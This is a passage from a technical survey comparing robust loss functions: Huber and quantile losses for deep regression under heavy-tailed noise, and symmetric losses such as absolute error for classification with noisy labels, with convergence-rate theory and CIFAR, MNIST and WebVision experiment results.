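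- The approximation error, S^(−γ), is the distance between the true function and the closest network. The exponent γ is the ratio of the function's smoothness (roughly, how many derivatives it has) to the number of its inputs.
- The Huber bias, k^(1−p), arises because the loss partly ignores noise beyond the threshold. If the noise is skewed, the ignored parts do not cancel.
- The stochastic error comes from fitting the noise in a finite sample. It is √(k/m) as long as k is below m^(1/p). For any higher threshold, and for squared error, it is m^(−(1−1/p)/2).

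For a function built from simpler ones, γ is the lowest ratio among the parts. For example, a function of 100 inputs has γ = 1 if it is built from twice-differentiable functions of two inputs. The network does not have to be designed around how the parts fit together.

The best threshold and network size balance these three terms. When p = 2, so that only the variance is finite, and γ = 1, the bias 1/k equals √(k/m) at k = m^(1/3), and both terms are m^(−1/3). Setting this equal to the approximation error 1/S gives S = n^(1/4). The error is then n^(−1/4), and the best threshold grows like n^(1/4).

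Squared error has no bias, but its stochastic error under heavy-tailed noise is m^(−1/4). Balancing this against 1/S gives S = n^(1/5) and an error of n^(−0.20). If the noise has light tails, as normal noise does, the stochastic error is m^(−1/2), and the same calculation gives an error of n^(−0.33). Halving the error therefore takes 32 times as much data for squared error under heavy-tailed noise, 16 times as much for the tuned Huber loss, and 8 times as much for squared error under light-tailed noise.

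The formulas also show that, in general, a tuned Huber loss converges as fast with p finite moments as squared error does with 2p − 1. Its advantage is greatest for functions that are easy to approximate. As γ grows, the three exponents in the example approach 1/3 for the tuned Huber loss, 1/4 for squared error and 1/2 for light-tailed noise. When γ is small, the exponents are closer together because approximation error is the main limit on the convergence rate.

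The losses also differ in how often a dataset gives an unusually large error. For the tuned Huber loss, the probability that the error exceeds D times its typical size falls exponentially in D². For squared error, the guaranteed bound on this probability falls only like D^(−2p), which is D^(−4) when only the variance is finite (p = 2).

### How a flexible network turns outliers into error

When the noise has finite variance, squared error does worse than robust losses in networks but not in linear models, because a network can fit an outlier while hardly changing its predictions elsewhere. Fan and colleagues prove that a ReLU network of complexity S can take the value 1 or −1 at about S chosen points and stay constant almost everywhere else. Narrowing these spikes takes little extra network depth or width, because the required amount grows only with the logarithm of the inverse of the spike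 size.

Their lower bound uses this ability. Suppose the true function is zero everywhere and M = 1. With n = 10,000, S = 100 and p = 2, let the noise be +10 or −10 with a total probability of 1% and zero otherwise, so that its variance is 1. A network can spike to 1 or −1 at the roughly 100 outliers and equal a constant u elsewhere. Under squared error, each spike reduces the loss at its outlier from 50 to 40.5, which reduces the total loss by about 950. The offset u adds u²/2 to the loss at each of the other 9,900 samples. The network therefore fits the training data as well as the true function does even if u is about 0.44.

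Under a Huber loss, each spike lowers the loss by only k, so the largest such offset is 0.28 for k = 4 and 0.14 for k = 1. In general, the largest offset is of order √(k/m), the same as the stochastic error in the upper bound. The rates for squared error and for the tuned Huber loss are therefore sharp up to logarithmic factors.

The lower bound shows how bad a nearly optimal network can be, but it does not cover the exact minimiser, because setting u to zero in the example would reduce the training loss further. Fan and colleagues believe this restriction is an artefact of their proof. The noise distribution also changes with n and S, so the bound does not imply that squared error converges this slowly for any one fixed noise distribution.

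Squared error only partly explains the slow rate. Kuchibhotla and Patra (2022) showed that minimising squared error over all functions of a given smoothness, instead of over networks, reaches the light-tailed rate once p is at least 2 + 1/γ. For γ = 1 and p = 3, this rate is n^(−0.33), compared with n^(−0.25) for networks. Limiting how steep the network can be would rule out narrow spikes and might close this gap. Fan and colleagues left open whether networks with such a limit can still approximate functions as well, and noted that these networks lacked efficient training algorithms.

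### Symmetric noise and the choice of threshold

When the noise is symmetric, the effects of clipping large positive and negative errors in the Huber loss cancel on average. The true function then minimises the expected Huber loss at any threshold k, and the bias disappears, so k can stay fixed as the data grow. The stochastic error is then of order m^(−1/2), as for light-tailed noise, and for γ = 1 the total error is n^(−0.33). This requires only that the noise has a finite mean absolute value, so its variance can be infinite. Symmetry does not improve the rate for squared error, since the noise in the lower bound is already symmetric.

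If the noise is skewed but has light tails, the bias shrinks very quickly as k rises. A threshold of σ√(2 log n), where σ is the scale of the noise, makes it negligible. This is 4.3σ for 10,000 samples and 5.3σ for a million. The table gives the best threshold and the resulting error for γ = 1, again without constants and logarithmic factors in the error:

| Noise | Best k | Error, tuned Huber loss | Error, squared error |
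|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed, 2 finite moments | n^0.25 | n^−0.25 | n^−0.20 |
| Skewed, 3 finite moments | n^0.14 | n^−0.29 | n^−0.25 |
| Skewed, 4 finite moments | n^0.10 | n^−0.30 | n^−0.27 |
| Skewed, light-tailed | √(log n) | n^−0.33 | n^−0.33 |
| Symmetric, 2 finite moments | fixed | n^−0.33 | n^−0.20 |

For skewed noise with two finite moments, the threshold k should rise by a factor of about 1.8 for every tenfold increase in data. For one-sided contamination, Fraiman and colleagues found that the best threshold for estimating a single value instead falls as the sample grows. The advice differs because extreme values under heavy-tailed noise are genuine and belong in the mean that the network should learn, while those from contamination are errors that don't. Under heavy-tailed noise, the loss therefore has to take more of the extreme values into account as the required accuracy increases.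 Anyone who sees large residuals has to decide whether they are genuine values or errors before choosing how to scale k.

The theory also requires the threshold k to be at least 4M, and higher if the noise is large, because the proof relies on most residuals falling in the quadratic part of the loss. If M = 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, k must be at least 4. For estimating a single value with normal noise, a threshold of 4 lowers efficiency by less than 0.01%. The theory therefore does not cover thresholds such as 1.345, where the classical loss of efficiency on clean data becomes noticeable.

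A simpler remedy is to clip the targets at −k and k and then train with squared error. Fan and colleagues expect this to give a comparable rate for skewed noise. It does not benefit from symmetric noise, because it clips around zero rather than around the prediction. For example, if the true value at some input is 3 and k is 4, noise of +2 becomes +1, while noise of −2 is unchanged.

### Thresholds that are too high, and infinite variance

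The best threshold depends on the number of finite moments and the smoothness of the function, which are both usually unknown. If the threshold k exceeds m^(1/p), the guarantee by Fan and colleagues for unusually bad datasets is as weak as the one for squared error. *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks*, which Ding, Li and Xue revised in November 2026, attributes this weakness to the proof rather than the Huber loss. The earlier argument used tail probabilities that added unnecessary uncertainty. The paper uses sharper inequalities to prove an exponential guarantee for every threshold above the minimum.

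The guarantee still weakens as k rises. For noise with a finite variance, the error exceeds its typical size by more than a multiple of

√(k × log(2/δ) / n)

with probability at most δ. For 10,000 samples and δ = 1%, this expression is 0.07 at k = 10, roughly the tuned threshold in the example with p = 2. It is 0.73 at k = 1,000. Once k is as large as n, it exceeds 1 and promises almost nothing. That is as it should be, because the loss is then practically squared error. The result protects someone who sets the threshold moderately too high, but it does not make the threshold irrelevant.

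*New Empirical Process Tools* also covers noise with infinite variance, where p is between 1 and 2. The stochastic error in its bound is then k/√m instead of √(k/m), which favours lower thresholds. Balancing this error against the bias gives k = m^(1/(2p)) and an error of m^(−(1−1/p)/2). The paper's bound on the average error when training with squared error has the same exponent, so the paper does not show that Huber loss converges faster in this range. The advantage of Huber loss here is the exponential guarantee against unusually bad datasets.

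The bound for infinite variance is probably not sharp. For the tuned Huber loss, its exponent is close to 1/4 when p is just below 2 and jumps to 1/3 at p = 2, although the noise hardly changes. Estimating the mean requires some condition on the tails. If only the first moment is finite, the worst-case error does not go to zero even for linear models, as the paper notes, citing Sun and colleagues (2020).

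### Quantile losses

Minimising absolute error estimates the median, which is defined even when the target has no finite moments. Absolute error is a special case of the quantile losses, which multiply the absolute residual by τ when the residual is positive and by 1 − τ when it is negative. Setting τ = 0.5 gives half the absolute error. In general, minimising a quantile loss estimates the value that the target stays below with probability τ.

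*New Empirical Process Tools* proves that networks trained with quantile losses have a stochastic error of order m^(−1/2) without moment assumptions. For γ = 1, the total error is n^(−0.33), even if the noise has no finite mean. The theorem instead requires the target's density to be bounded above everywhere and bounded below by a positive constant near the quantile. The lower bound ensures that enough samples fall near the quantile to locate it.

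Under skewed noise with two finite moments, a network can learn the median at the rate n^(−0.33), whereas a network trained with the tuned Huber loss learns the mean at n^(−0.25). The second rate is slower because the target is the mean. Someone who needs only the median can get the faster rate and has no threshold to choose.

### The largest error anywhere

A network with a small root-mean-square error can still have large errors in small regions of the input space. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks*, published in June 2026, studies the largest error over the whole input space. It proves that, for sufficiently large ReLU networks trained with squared error, this error can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/(d+1)), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of inputs. At that rate, halving the error with eight inputs takes 512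 times as much data. The largest error can shrink this slowly even when the root-mean-square error converges at the best possible rate.

If the slope of a function is bounded, a bump of height h can be as narrow as about h, so it covers a share of about h^d of the d-dimensional input space. It then adds about h^(d+2) to the mean squared error, which is tiny when d is large. A ReLU network can form such a bump because its slope can change abruptly.

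A Huber loss can't prevent this. The theorem assumes noise of at most 1 in absolute value and network outputs between −M and M, so no residual exceeds 1 + 2M. The robustness theory requires a Huber threshold of at least 4M. When M is above 0.5, this threshold is larger than every residual, so the Huber loss is identical to squared error.

The paper's remedy is to replace ReLU with smooth activation functions such as SiLU and GELU, which many current language models use. If all the network's derivatives stay within certain limits, a narrow bump is no longer possible, and the largest error shrinks almost as fast as the root-mean-square error. The largest error's rate then depends on γ and no longer on d. For γ = 1 and p = 2, balancing the terms in the paper's bounds gives rates of about n^(−0.20) for the tuned Huber loss and n^(−0.17) for squared error, so the bound for the Huber loss still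 shrinks faster.

The paper assumes the limits on the derivatives, but ordinary training does not enforce them. It proves that smooth networks can approximate smooth functions while staying within such limits, but only on part of the input space, which can be made arbitrarily close to the whole.

The paper also reports simulations with eight inputs and small networks of depth and width 4. The noise was a t-distributed variable with two degrees of freedom, which has infinite variance, multiplied by a factor that depended on the input. The table shows average errors over 100 runs with 2,048 samples. In a ResNet, each block adds its output to its input.

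| Threshold k | ReLU, root-mean-square | ReLU, largest | SiLU ResNet, root-mean-square | SiLU ResNet, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 1.60 | 0.24 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.62 | 0.24 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 1.63 | 0.24 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 1.71 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.83 | 0.30 | 1.34 |

Changing the architecture made more difference than changing the threshold. Thresholds up to 1 worked about equally well, which fits the theory for symmetric noise, and the highest threshold was the worst. But the true function in these simulations reaches about 3.9, so the theory would require a threshold of at least 15. All five tested thresholds were below that, and the lower ones performed better. The simulations did not include squared error, so they do not show how much the Huber loss gained over it.

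### Optimisation, interpolation and constants

All these bounds apply to networks whose training loss is close to the lowest their architecture can reach. Fan and colleagues show that if the training loss is within δ² of that minimum, the error grows by at most a multiple of δ. Keeping this extra error near 0.1 means getting the training loss within about 0.01 of the global minimum. None of the theorems establishes whether gradient descent gets that close, or how much longer it takes when the loss caps the gradient. *Risk Bounds* states that its theory does not apply to local minima.

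The bounds also favour small networks. In the example with p = 2, the best complexity S is n^(1/4), which is about 32 for a million samples, before constants and logarithmic factors. If S is as large as n, then m is 1 and the stochastic error no longer shrinks, so the theory does not cover networks large enough to interpolate. *Risk Bounds* limits the size of the weights instead of their number, so it formally covers large networks. But a network that fits every bad target exactly will usually need large weights, and the paper's bound grows like b^(l+1).

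For realistic amounts of data, the omitted constants can matter more than the rates. The ratio between n^(−0.20) and n^(−0.25) is 1.6 for 10,000 samples and 2.0 for a million, so a twofold difference in constants could cancel the advantage of the Huber loss. The full bounds also replace n by n/(log n)^6, and (log n)^6 is larger than n until n reaches about 24 million.

On clean data with light tails, the classical drop in efficiency from using a robust loss affects only the constants in the error bound. Squared error, the Huber loss and, for symmetric noise, absolute error all converge at n^(−0.33) when γ = 1. A loss that needs 5% more data than squared error would have the same rate as one that needs 57% more.

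## Theory of classification with wrong labels

The main theorem about wrong class labels is that, under some losses, symmetric label noise does not change which classifier is best. This is a stronger result than the theory gives for regression, where it compares how fast the error shrinks under different losses.

### Absolute error on class probabilities

Suppose a network gives a picture probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox, and the label is "cat". Written as probabilities, the label is 1, 0, 0. Absolute error adds up the differences, 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. In general, the labelled class contributes 1 − p, where p is its predicted probability. The other classes contribute their combined probability, which is also 1 − p, so

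absolute error = 2(1 − p).

This loss never exceeds 2, however confidently the network contradicts the label, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit.

*Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) bases its theory on another property, symmetry. A loss is symmetric if its sum over all K possible labels is the same for every prediction. Absolute error is symmetric because the probabilities add up to one, which makes the sum always 2K − 2. For the cat picture, the sum is 0.6 + 1.6 + 1.8 = 4. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, because its sum is 4.27 for the cat picture and 3.30 if the network gives all three classes equal probability. Squared error on the probabilities is not symmetric either, but its sum stays between K − 1 and 2K − 2.

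### Why symmetric noise does not change the best classifier

Let L(i) be the loss of a prediction if the label is i, and let C be the constant total. Symmetric noise with rate η leaves the true label y in place with probability 1 − η and replaces it with each of the other classes with probability η/(K − 1). The expected loss is then

(1 − η) L(y) + η/(K − 1) × (sum of L(i) over the wrong classes).

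For a symmetric loss, the sum in brackets is C − L(y), so the expected loss equals

ηC/(K − 1) + (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) × L(y).

Averaging over all inputs gives the same relation between the noisy and clean risks, where risk means the expected loss over the whole distribution. As with the symmetric losses for preference labels, the noisy risk equals the clean risk times a factor, plus a constant. The factor is positive as long as η is below (K − 1)/K, so any two classifiers rank in the same order under both risks. The proof assumes nothing about the data or the network, so it also covers networks too small to separate the classes well.

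With 10 classes and 40% wrong labels, the noisy risk under absolute error is 0.8 + 0.556 × the clean risk. Two classifiers with clean risks of 0.20 and 0.30 have noisy risks of 0.911 and 0.967, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.1 to 0.056. If the loss differences fluctuate from sample to sample as much as with clean labels, telling the classifiers apart takes 1/0.556², or about 3.2, times as many samples. But if both classifiers always predict with full confidence and one of them is right wherever they disagree, about 36% of the labels on those samples match neither prediction. This reduces the fluctuations, and the factor falls to about 2.1 when the classifiers are almost equally good.

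Other losses can't avoid this need for more data. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) measures how much of the true class's lead over its rivals survives the noise. For symmetric noise, this share κ is the same factor, 0.556 in the example. The paper proves that no method trained only on n noisily labelled examples can guarantee an excess error rate below the order of 1/(κ√n) for all problems with the same κ. Minimising the number of errors on the noisy labels achieves this order, up to logarithmic factors, if the candidate classifiers include the best one for the noisy data. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for two classes.

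### Noise that depends on the input or the class

Some pictures are harder to label than others, so the noise rate η can vary with the input. If the wrong labels still fall evenly on the other K − 1 classes, the factor 1 − ηK/(K − 1) acts as a weight on each input. With 10 classes, the weight is 1 where all labels are correct and 0.11 where 80% are wrong. A network that can't fit everything will then favour the inputs with reliable labels. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the classifier with the lowest clean risk also minimises the noisy risk if its clean risk is zero, because its loss is then zero on every input, whatever the weights. If the lowest clean risk is ρ, the classifier that minimises the noisy risk has a clean risk of at most ρ divided by the smallest weight.

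When some confusions are more likely than others, their theorem needs three conditions:

- The lowest clean risk is zero.
- The loss for any label lies between 0 and C/(K − 1), which is 2 for absolute error.
- Each class receives its correct label more often than any particular wrong one.

The proof replaces L(y) with C minus the losses for the wrong classes. The expected noisy loss then equals a constant minus a weighted sum of those losses. Each weight is the probability of the correct label minus that of one wrong label, so all the weights are positive. The noisy loss is therefore lowest when every wrong class has the largest possible loss, which a classifier with zero clean risk achieves.

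Zero clean risk requires that the classes do not overlap and that the network gives the correct class a probability of 1 for every input, which an ordinary classifier can approach but never reach. If the clean risk is above zero, the conclusion can fail. Suppose that 55% of pictures with a certain blurred appearance show cats and 45% show dogs, and that annotators label 30% of the cats as dogs but never the reverse. Only 38.5% of these pictures are then labeled "cat", and a flexible network trained with absolute error will learn to predict "dog" for them.

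Zhu and colleagues show exactly when this can happen. If the input determines the true class with certainty, the third condition is enough to keep that class the most common label. If classes can overlap in any way, only noise that spreads wrong labels evenly is guaranteed to preserve the most likely class.

### What absolute error gives up on clean data

Minimising cross-entropy is maximum-likelihood estimation, and its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Absolute error behaves differently. If class i has true probability qᵢ and predicted probability uᵢ, the expected absolute error is

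2 × (1 − sum of qᵢuᵢ).

Expected absolute error falls as the average of the true probabilities, weighted by the predicted ones, rises. It is therefore lowest when the model gives all the weight to the most likely class. For example, if a picture has a 60% chance of showing a cat, 30% a dog and 10% a fox, predicting these probabilities gives an expected absolute error of 1.08, while predicting a cat with certainty gives 0.80. Under cross-entropy, predicting the true probabilities gives an expected loss of 0.90, while predicting a cat with certainty gives an infinite loss.

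With two classes, this is again the difference between the mean and the median. If 1 stands for "cat" and 0 for "dog", the mean of the labels is the probability of a cat, while their median is 1 or 0. An appendix by Ghosh and colleagues gives the true probabilities as the minimiser of absolute error too, but it compares the prediction directly with those probabilities, whereas training compares the prediction with one label at a time. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (Olmin and Lindsten, 2022) derives the correct minimiser for two classes, which is 0 or 1.

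The most likely class still gets the highest score, so the classifier loses no accuracy in the limit of unlimited data. It does lose calibration, the property that predictions made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, prove that every symmetric loss suitable for two-class problems has this drawback, because one can tell only which class is more likely from its minimiser.

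This matters when a decision depends on more than the likeliest class. A doctor may want to order another test if a patient has a 20% chance of a serious disease, but in the limit a network trained with absolute error would estimate that chance as zero. The same problem arises when a system should pass uncertain cases to a person.

### Cross-entropy under the same noise

Olmin and Lindsten question whether symmetric losses offer any theoretical advantage in return. With unlimited data, a flexible network trained with cross-entropy learns the probabilities of the noisy labels. Under symmetric noise, a class with true probability q has the noisy probability

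(1 − ηK/(K − 1)) × q + η/(K − 1).

With 10 classes and 40% wrong labels spread evenly over the other classes, a class with true probability q appears as the label with probability 0.556q + 0.044. A picture that certainly shows a cat is labeled "cat" with probability 0.6 and gets each other label with probability 0.044. Because the same increasing formula applies to every class, the most probable class stays the same, and so does the prediction. This remains true if the noise rate varies with the input, provided that wrong labels still spread evenly.

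In the limit, cross-entropy is therefore as accurate as absolute error. Its probabilities are also miscalibrated, but they are underconfident. For example, the network assigns a probability of 60% to "cat" for a cat picture that it always classifies correctly. If the noise rate is known and the same everywhere, subtracting 0.044 and dividing by 0.556 recovers the true probability. This does not work for absolute error, which reduces every probability to 0 or 1. Olmin and Lindsten do not pursue such corrections because the noise rate is rarely known.

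A two-class problem with 5,000 points illustrates the drop in confidence. Training stopped when the loss on separate validation data began to rise. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered accuracy only from 99.2% to 98.4%, but made the network clearly less certain.

Zhu and colleagues provide stronger evidence that cross-entropy can tolerate noise. They used DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, to turn pictures into features, and then trained only a linear classifier on those features. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in 10 classes, cross-entropy reached 99.3% accuracy with clean labels, 99.1% with 40% symmetric noise and 98.8% with 70%. At 90% noise, where the true class is no more common than any other, accuracy fell to 10%. They also compared cross-entropy with absolute error on clean labels and on labels that contain real human mistakes:

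| Training labels | Cross-entropy | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10, four sets with milder human errors | 98.7–98.8% | 99.0–99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, worst human labels, 40% wrong | 95.7% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 92.9% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100, human labels | 83.2% | 82.6% |

Absolute error gained at most 0.4 points with noisy labels and lost about two points on clean CIFAR-100. These results are for linear classifiers, which have limited capacity to memorise individual labels. In the same study, a full network trained from scratch overfitted.

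### Memorising wrong labels under absolute error

The symmetry theorem applies to expected loss over the whole distribution, where no classifier can predict from the input which labels will be wrong. On a finite training set, a flexible network can memorise the wrong labels. With 10 classes and 40% noise, a network that always predicts the true class with certainty has an average absolute error of about 0.8 on the training data, while one that memorises every label has an error of zero. Fully minimising the training loss therefore leads the network to memorise wrong labels, just as robust regression losses lose their protection once a network fits every target exactly.

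Olmin and Lindsten tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They used 50,000 training images, a network with one hidden layer of 500 units, and symmetric noise of 0%, 30% or 50%. With cross-entropy, the network fitted almost all the training labels, including the wrong ones, within 500 passes through the data, and accuracy on clean test images fell as training went on. With absolute error and random starting weights, test accuracy stayed high over 5,000 passes.

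Olmin and Lindsten then trained with absolute error again, but started from the weights that cross-entropy had produced. These networks overfitted much as they had under cross-entropy. They also reached a lower training loss than the networks started from random weights, so the randomly started networks had not reached the global minimum that the theorem describes. Olmin and Lindsten conclude that the randomly started networks were stuck in local minima, but the experiment does not rule out a very flat region, where progress is too slow to notice.

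The gradient suggests why the starting point matters so much. Under absolute error, the gradient with respect to the labelled class's score has size 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives that class. If a network learns the true classes first, it may give a wrong label a probability of 0.0001. The gradient then has size 0.0002, compared with almost 1 for cross-entropy, so the wrong label has little effect on the network. But if the network has already memorised the wrong label, p is close to 1 and the gradient is again close to zero, so training does little to undo the memorisation.

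### What defenders of symmetric losses can reply

The symmetry theorem holds for any set of classifiers, while the argument for cross-entropy requires a network flexible enough to represent the noisy probabilities. With 10 classes and 40% symmetric noise, the expected cross-entropy is 0.556 times its clean value plus 0.044 times its total over all labels. This total is lowest when the network gives every class equal probability. A flexible network can lower its confidence at each input without changing the predicted class, but a limited one may have to move its decision boundary. In the linear example that Mizrahi and colleagues rebuilt, the boundary moved enough to reduce accuracy under cross-entropy to 50% with 20% of the labels flipped. Symmetric noise could not have changed the best classifier under absolute error. This advantage of absolute error matters less for large networks, which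 can represent almost any set of probabilities.

Symmetric losses also have a guarantee for unequal error rates that does not require zero clean risk. Charoenphakdee and colleagues consider two sets of samples, labelled "positive" and "negative", that each contain some of the other class. Let π be the share of true positives in the "positive" set and π′ their share in the "negative" set. For the balanced risk, which gives both classes equal weight, a symmetric loss satisfies

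noisy risk = (π − π′) × clean risk + a constant.

The best classifier stays the same as long as π is larger than π′, and finding it doesn't require knowing either share. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) credits this result to van Rooyen and colleagues (2015). Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove a similar result for the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive sample above a random negative one.

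In their experiments with small networks, each set had 500 samples, with π = 0.65 and π′ = 0.45. The table shows accuracy on clean test data, averaged over the two classes, for two of the datasets. Unlike the sigmoid loss, the savage loss is not symmetric, although it is bounded and its gradient shrinks when the network confidently predicts a class other than the labelled one.

| Dataset | Sigmoid | Cross-entropy | Savage |
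|---|---|---|---|
| spambase | 80.9% | 72.6% | 73.6% |
| twonorm | 95.4% | 80.2% | 75.9% |

On clean data, the losses performed about equally well. The poor results of the savage loss suggest that symmetry does more than limit the influence of wrong labels. The theorem does not fully explain the gap between the sigmoid loss and cross-entropy. When the two sets are equally large, as they were here, a flexible network trained with cross-entropy on unlimited data would find the same boundary, so the difference must come from the small samples, the limits of the network or the course of training. Symmetric losses also did not prevent overfitting. In a test with larger networks on CIFAR-10, the AUC under the sigmoid loss fell as training continued, though more slowly than under the ordinary losses.

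Defenders can also object that the networks in Olmin and Lindsten's second test had already memorised the wrong labels, whereas people usually start from random weights or a network trained on other data. The test proves that absolute error permits memorisation, but not that ordinary training leads to it. Protection that depends on how a network is trained is still useful, but it can change with the optimiser, the architecture or the length of training, none of which the symmetry theorem covers.

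Absolute error can train so slowly that it fails to reach the global minimum and underfits even clean data. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, show that a loss can be symmetric without having the shape of absolute error. They split any loss into a symmetric part and a part that is the same for every label. For squared error on the probabilities, the symmetric part is equivalent to absolute error. For cross-entropy, it is the average score of all classes minus the score of the labelled class.

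This last loss is linear in the scores, so its gradient never shrinks. Under mild conditions, it is the only convex symmetric loss, up to scaling and added constants. But it has no lower bound, so the scores must be normalised to keep them from growing indefinitely. Lemire Paquin and colleagues combine it with absolute error to reduce underfitting. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) constructs other symmetric losses from functions of a single variable.

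## Experiments on classification with wrong labels

Most experiments on robust classification losses use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Researchers change a set share of the training labels, train a network from random weights and measure its accuracy on test images with correct labels. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) used a design in *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* that several later papers adopted. They trained an 8-layer convolutional network for 120 passes through CIFAR-10 and a 34-layer ResNet for 200 passes through CIFAR-100, and ran every setting three times. Symmetric noise affected 20% to 80% of the labels. Asymmetric noise changed 10% to 40% of the labels in certain classes to a similar class, such as from truck to automobile or from cat to dog.

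### Accuracy with correct labels

Runs without label noise show what a robust loss costs. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2019), in *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning*, Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, and Lemire Paquin and colleagues each trained networks with cross-entropy and with absolute error on correct labels:

| Study | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, absolute error | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, absolute error |
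|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 91.3% | 89.2% | 70.0% | 8.2% |
| Ou and Zhang | 93.0% | 91.9% | 71.0% | 9.9% |
| Lemire Paquin and colleagues | 93.5% | 88.8% | 77.3% | 16.7% |

With 10 classes, absolute error costs between one and five points. With 100 classes it fails almost completely, although guessing would give only 1%.

This failure is a problem of optimisation, so more images would not reduce it. In Ou and Zhang's runs on CIFAR-100, the network trained with absolute error classified only 10.3% of its training images correctly, while the same network trained with cross-entropy reached 99.97%. Ou and Zhang also trained on parts of WebVision, a collection of images from web searches for class names. With 200 and 400 classes, absolute error did no better than guessing, at accuracies of 0.5% and 0.25%, while cross-entropy reached about 70% in both cases.

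### Why absolute error stalls with many classes

An untrained network gives every class roughly the same probability, so with 100 classes the labelled class starts at about p = 0.01. The gradient with respect to that class's score is then 0.99 under cross-entropy (1 − p) and 0.0198 under absolute error (2p(1 − p)), which is 50 times smaller. With 10 classes, the gradients are 0.9 and 0.18, a ratio of 5. Some papers define absolute error as 1 − p instead of 2(1 − p), which doubles these ratios to 100 and 10.

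Ma and colleagues multiplied the absolute error loss by a constant, which is equivalent to raising the learning rate, but it still failed to converge on CIFAR-100 with 60% symmetric noise. A likely reason is that the gradient does not stay small. Multiplying the loss by 50 gives the same initial gradient as cross-entropy, but when p reaches 0.5 the gradient is 25, compared with 0.5 for cross-entropy, so a step size that suits the start of training is far too large later.

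Most of the delay comes at the beginning. If training could move a single sample's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), directly along the gradient, raising p from 1% to 2% would take 36 times as long under absolute error as under cross-entropy, while raising it from 10% to 50% would take only about twice as long. In practice the learning rate also shrinks on a fixed schedule, and Ou and Zhang found that it vanished before training had made much progress on most samples.

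The number of classes is not the only factor. Zhu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on DINOv2 features with absolute error and reached 90.7% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100, so good features can overcome the slow start to training. But on Clothing1M, a set of a million shop photographs with about 38% mislabelled, Wang and colleagues obtained 39.7% with absolute error and 71.7% with cross-entropy, even though the dataset has only 14 classes and the network had already been trained on another large image collection.

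### Accuracy as the noise rises

Lemire Paquin and colleagues tuned the weight decay separately for each loss and then trained with increasing noise:

| Training labels | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, absolute error | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% symmetric noise | 69.7% | 84.3% | 47.8% | 7.3% |
| 60% symmetric noise | 51.9% | 77.3% | 29.0% | 3.8% |
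| 80% symmetric noise | 32.6% | 47.9% | 14.7% | 2.4% |
| 20% asymmetric noise | 85.8% | 84.5% | 63.7% | 7.4% |
| 40% asymmetric noise | 75.4% | 58.7% | 45.5% | 5.6% |

On CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, absolute error gains far more from its robustness than it loses on clean data. At 40% noise, it loses 4.5 points compared with clean labels, while cross-entropy loses 24. With asymmetric noise, absolute error does worse than cross-entropy, even though most labels in every class are still correct. The theorem on asymmetric noise applies here only if a classifier can reach zero risk on clean data and training finds the minimum. Results for absolute error also varied a good deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points at 30% asymmetric noise.

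Wang and colleagues checked which labels the networks had learned. With 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, a 56-layer network trained with cross-entropy reproduced 75% of the wrong labels and 96% of the correct ones. With absolute error, it reproduced only 8% of the wrong labels but also only 74% of the correct ones. Final test accuracy was similar, at 63.3% for cross-entropy and 66.9% for absolute error.

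These accuracies were measured at the end of training. *On Information Captured by Neural Networks* (Harutyunyan, 2023) recounts that networks tend to learn simple, general patterns first and memorise individual labels later. The same cross-entropy network peaked at 81.6% test accuracy during training, while absolute error never exceeded 67.0%. Cross-entropy also had the higher peak with a 20-layer network and with 80% noise. Wang and colleagues used the test set to find these peaks, which overstates them, and someone with only noisy labels would need another way to decide when to stop. Even so, much of the advantage of absolute error in such experiments depends on training cross-entropy for too long.

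### Generalised and symmetric cross-entropy

Zhang and Sabuncu proposed generalised cross-entropy in 2018 to combine the fast start of cross-entropy with the robustness of absolute error. Its formula is

(1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1.

As q approaches 0 the loss becomes cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is 1 − p. The gradient with respect to the labelled score has size p^q(1 − p). With the usual setting of q = 0.7 and p = 0.01, this is 0.039, about 25 times smaller than under cross-entropy. For a label with almost no predicted probability, p = 0.0001, it is 0.0016. At this setting the loss is somewhat less robust than 1 − p but learns faster at the start of training, although the start is still slow with 100 classes.

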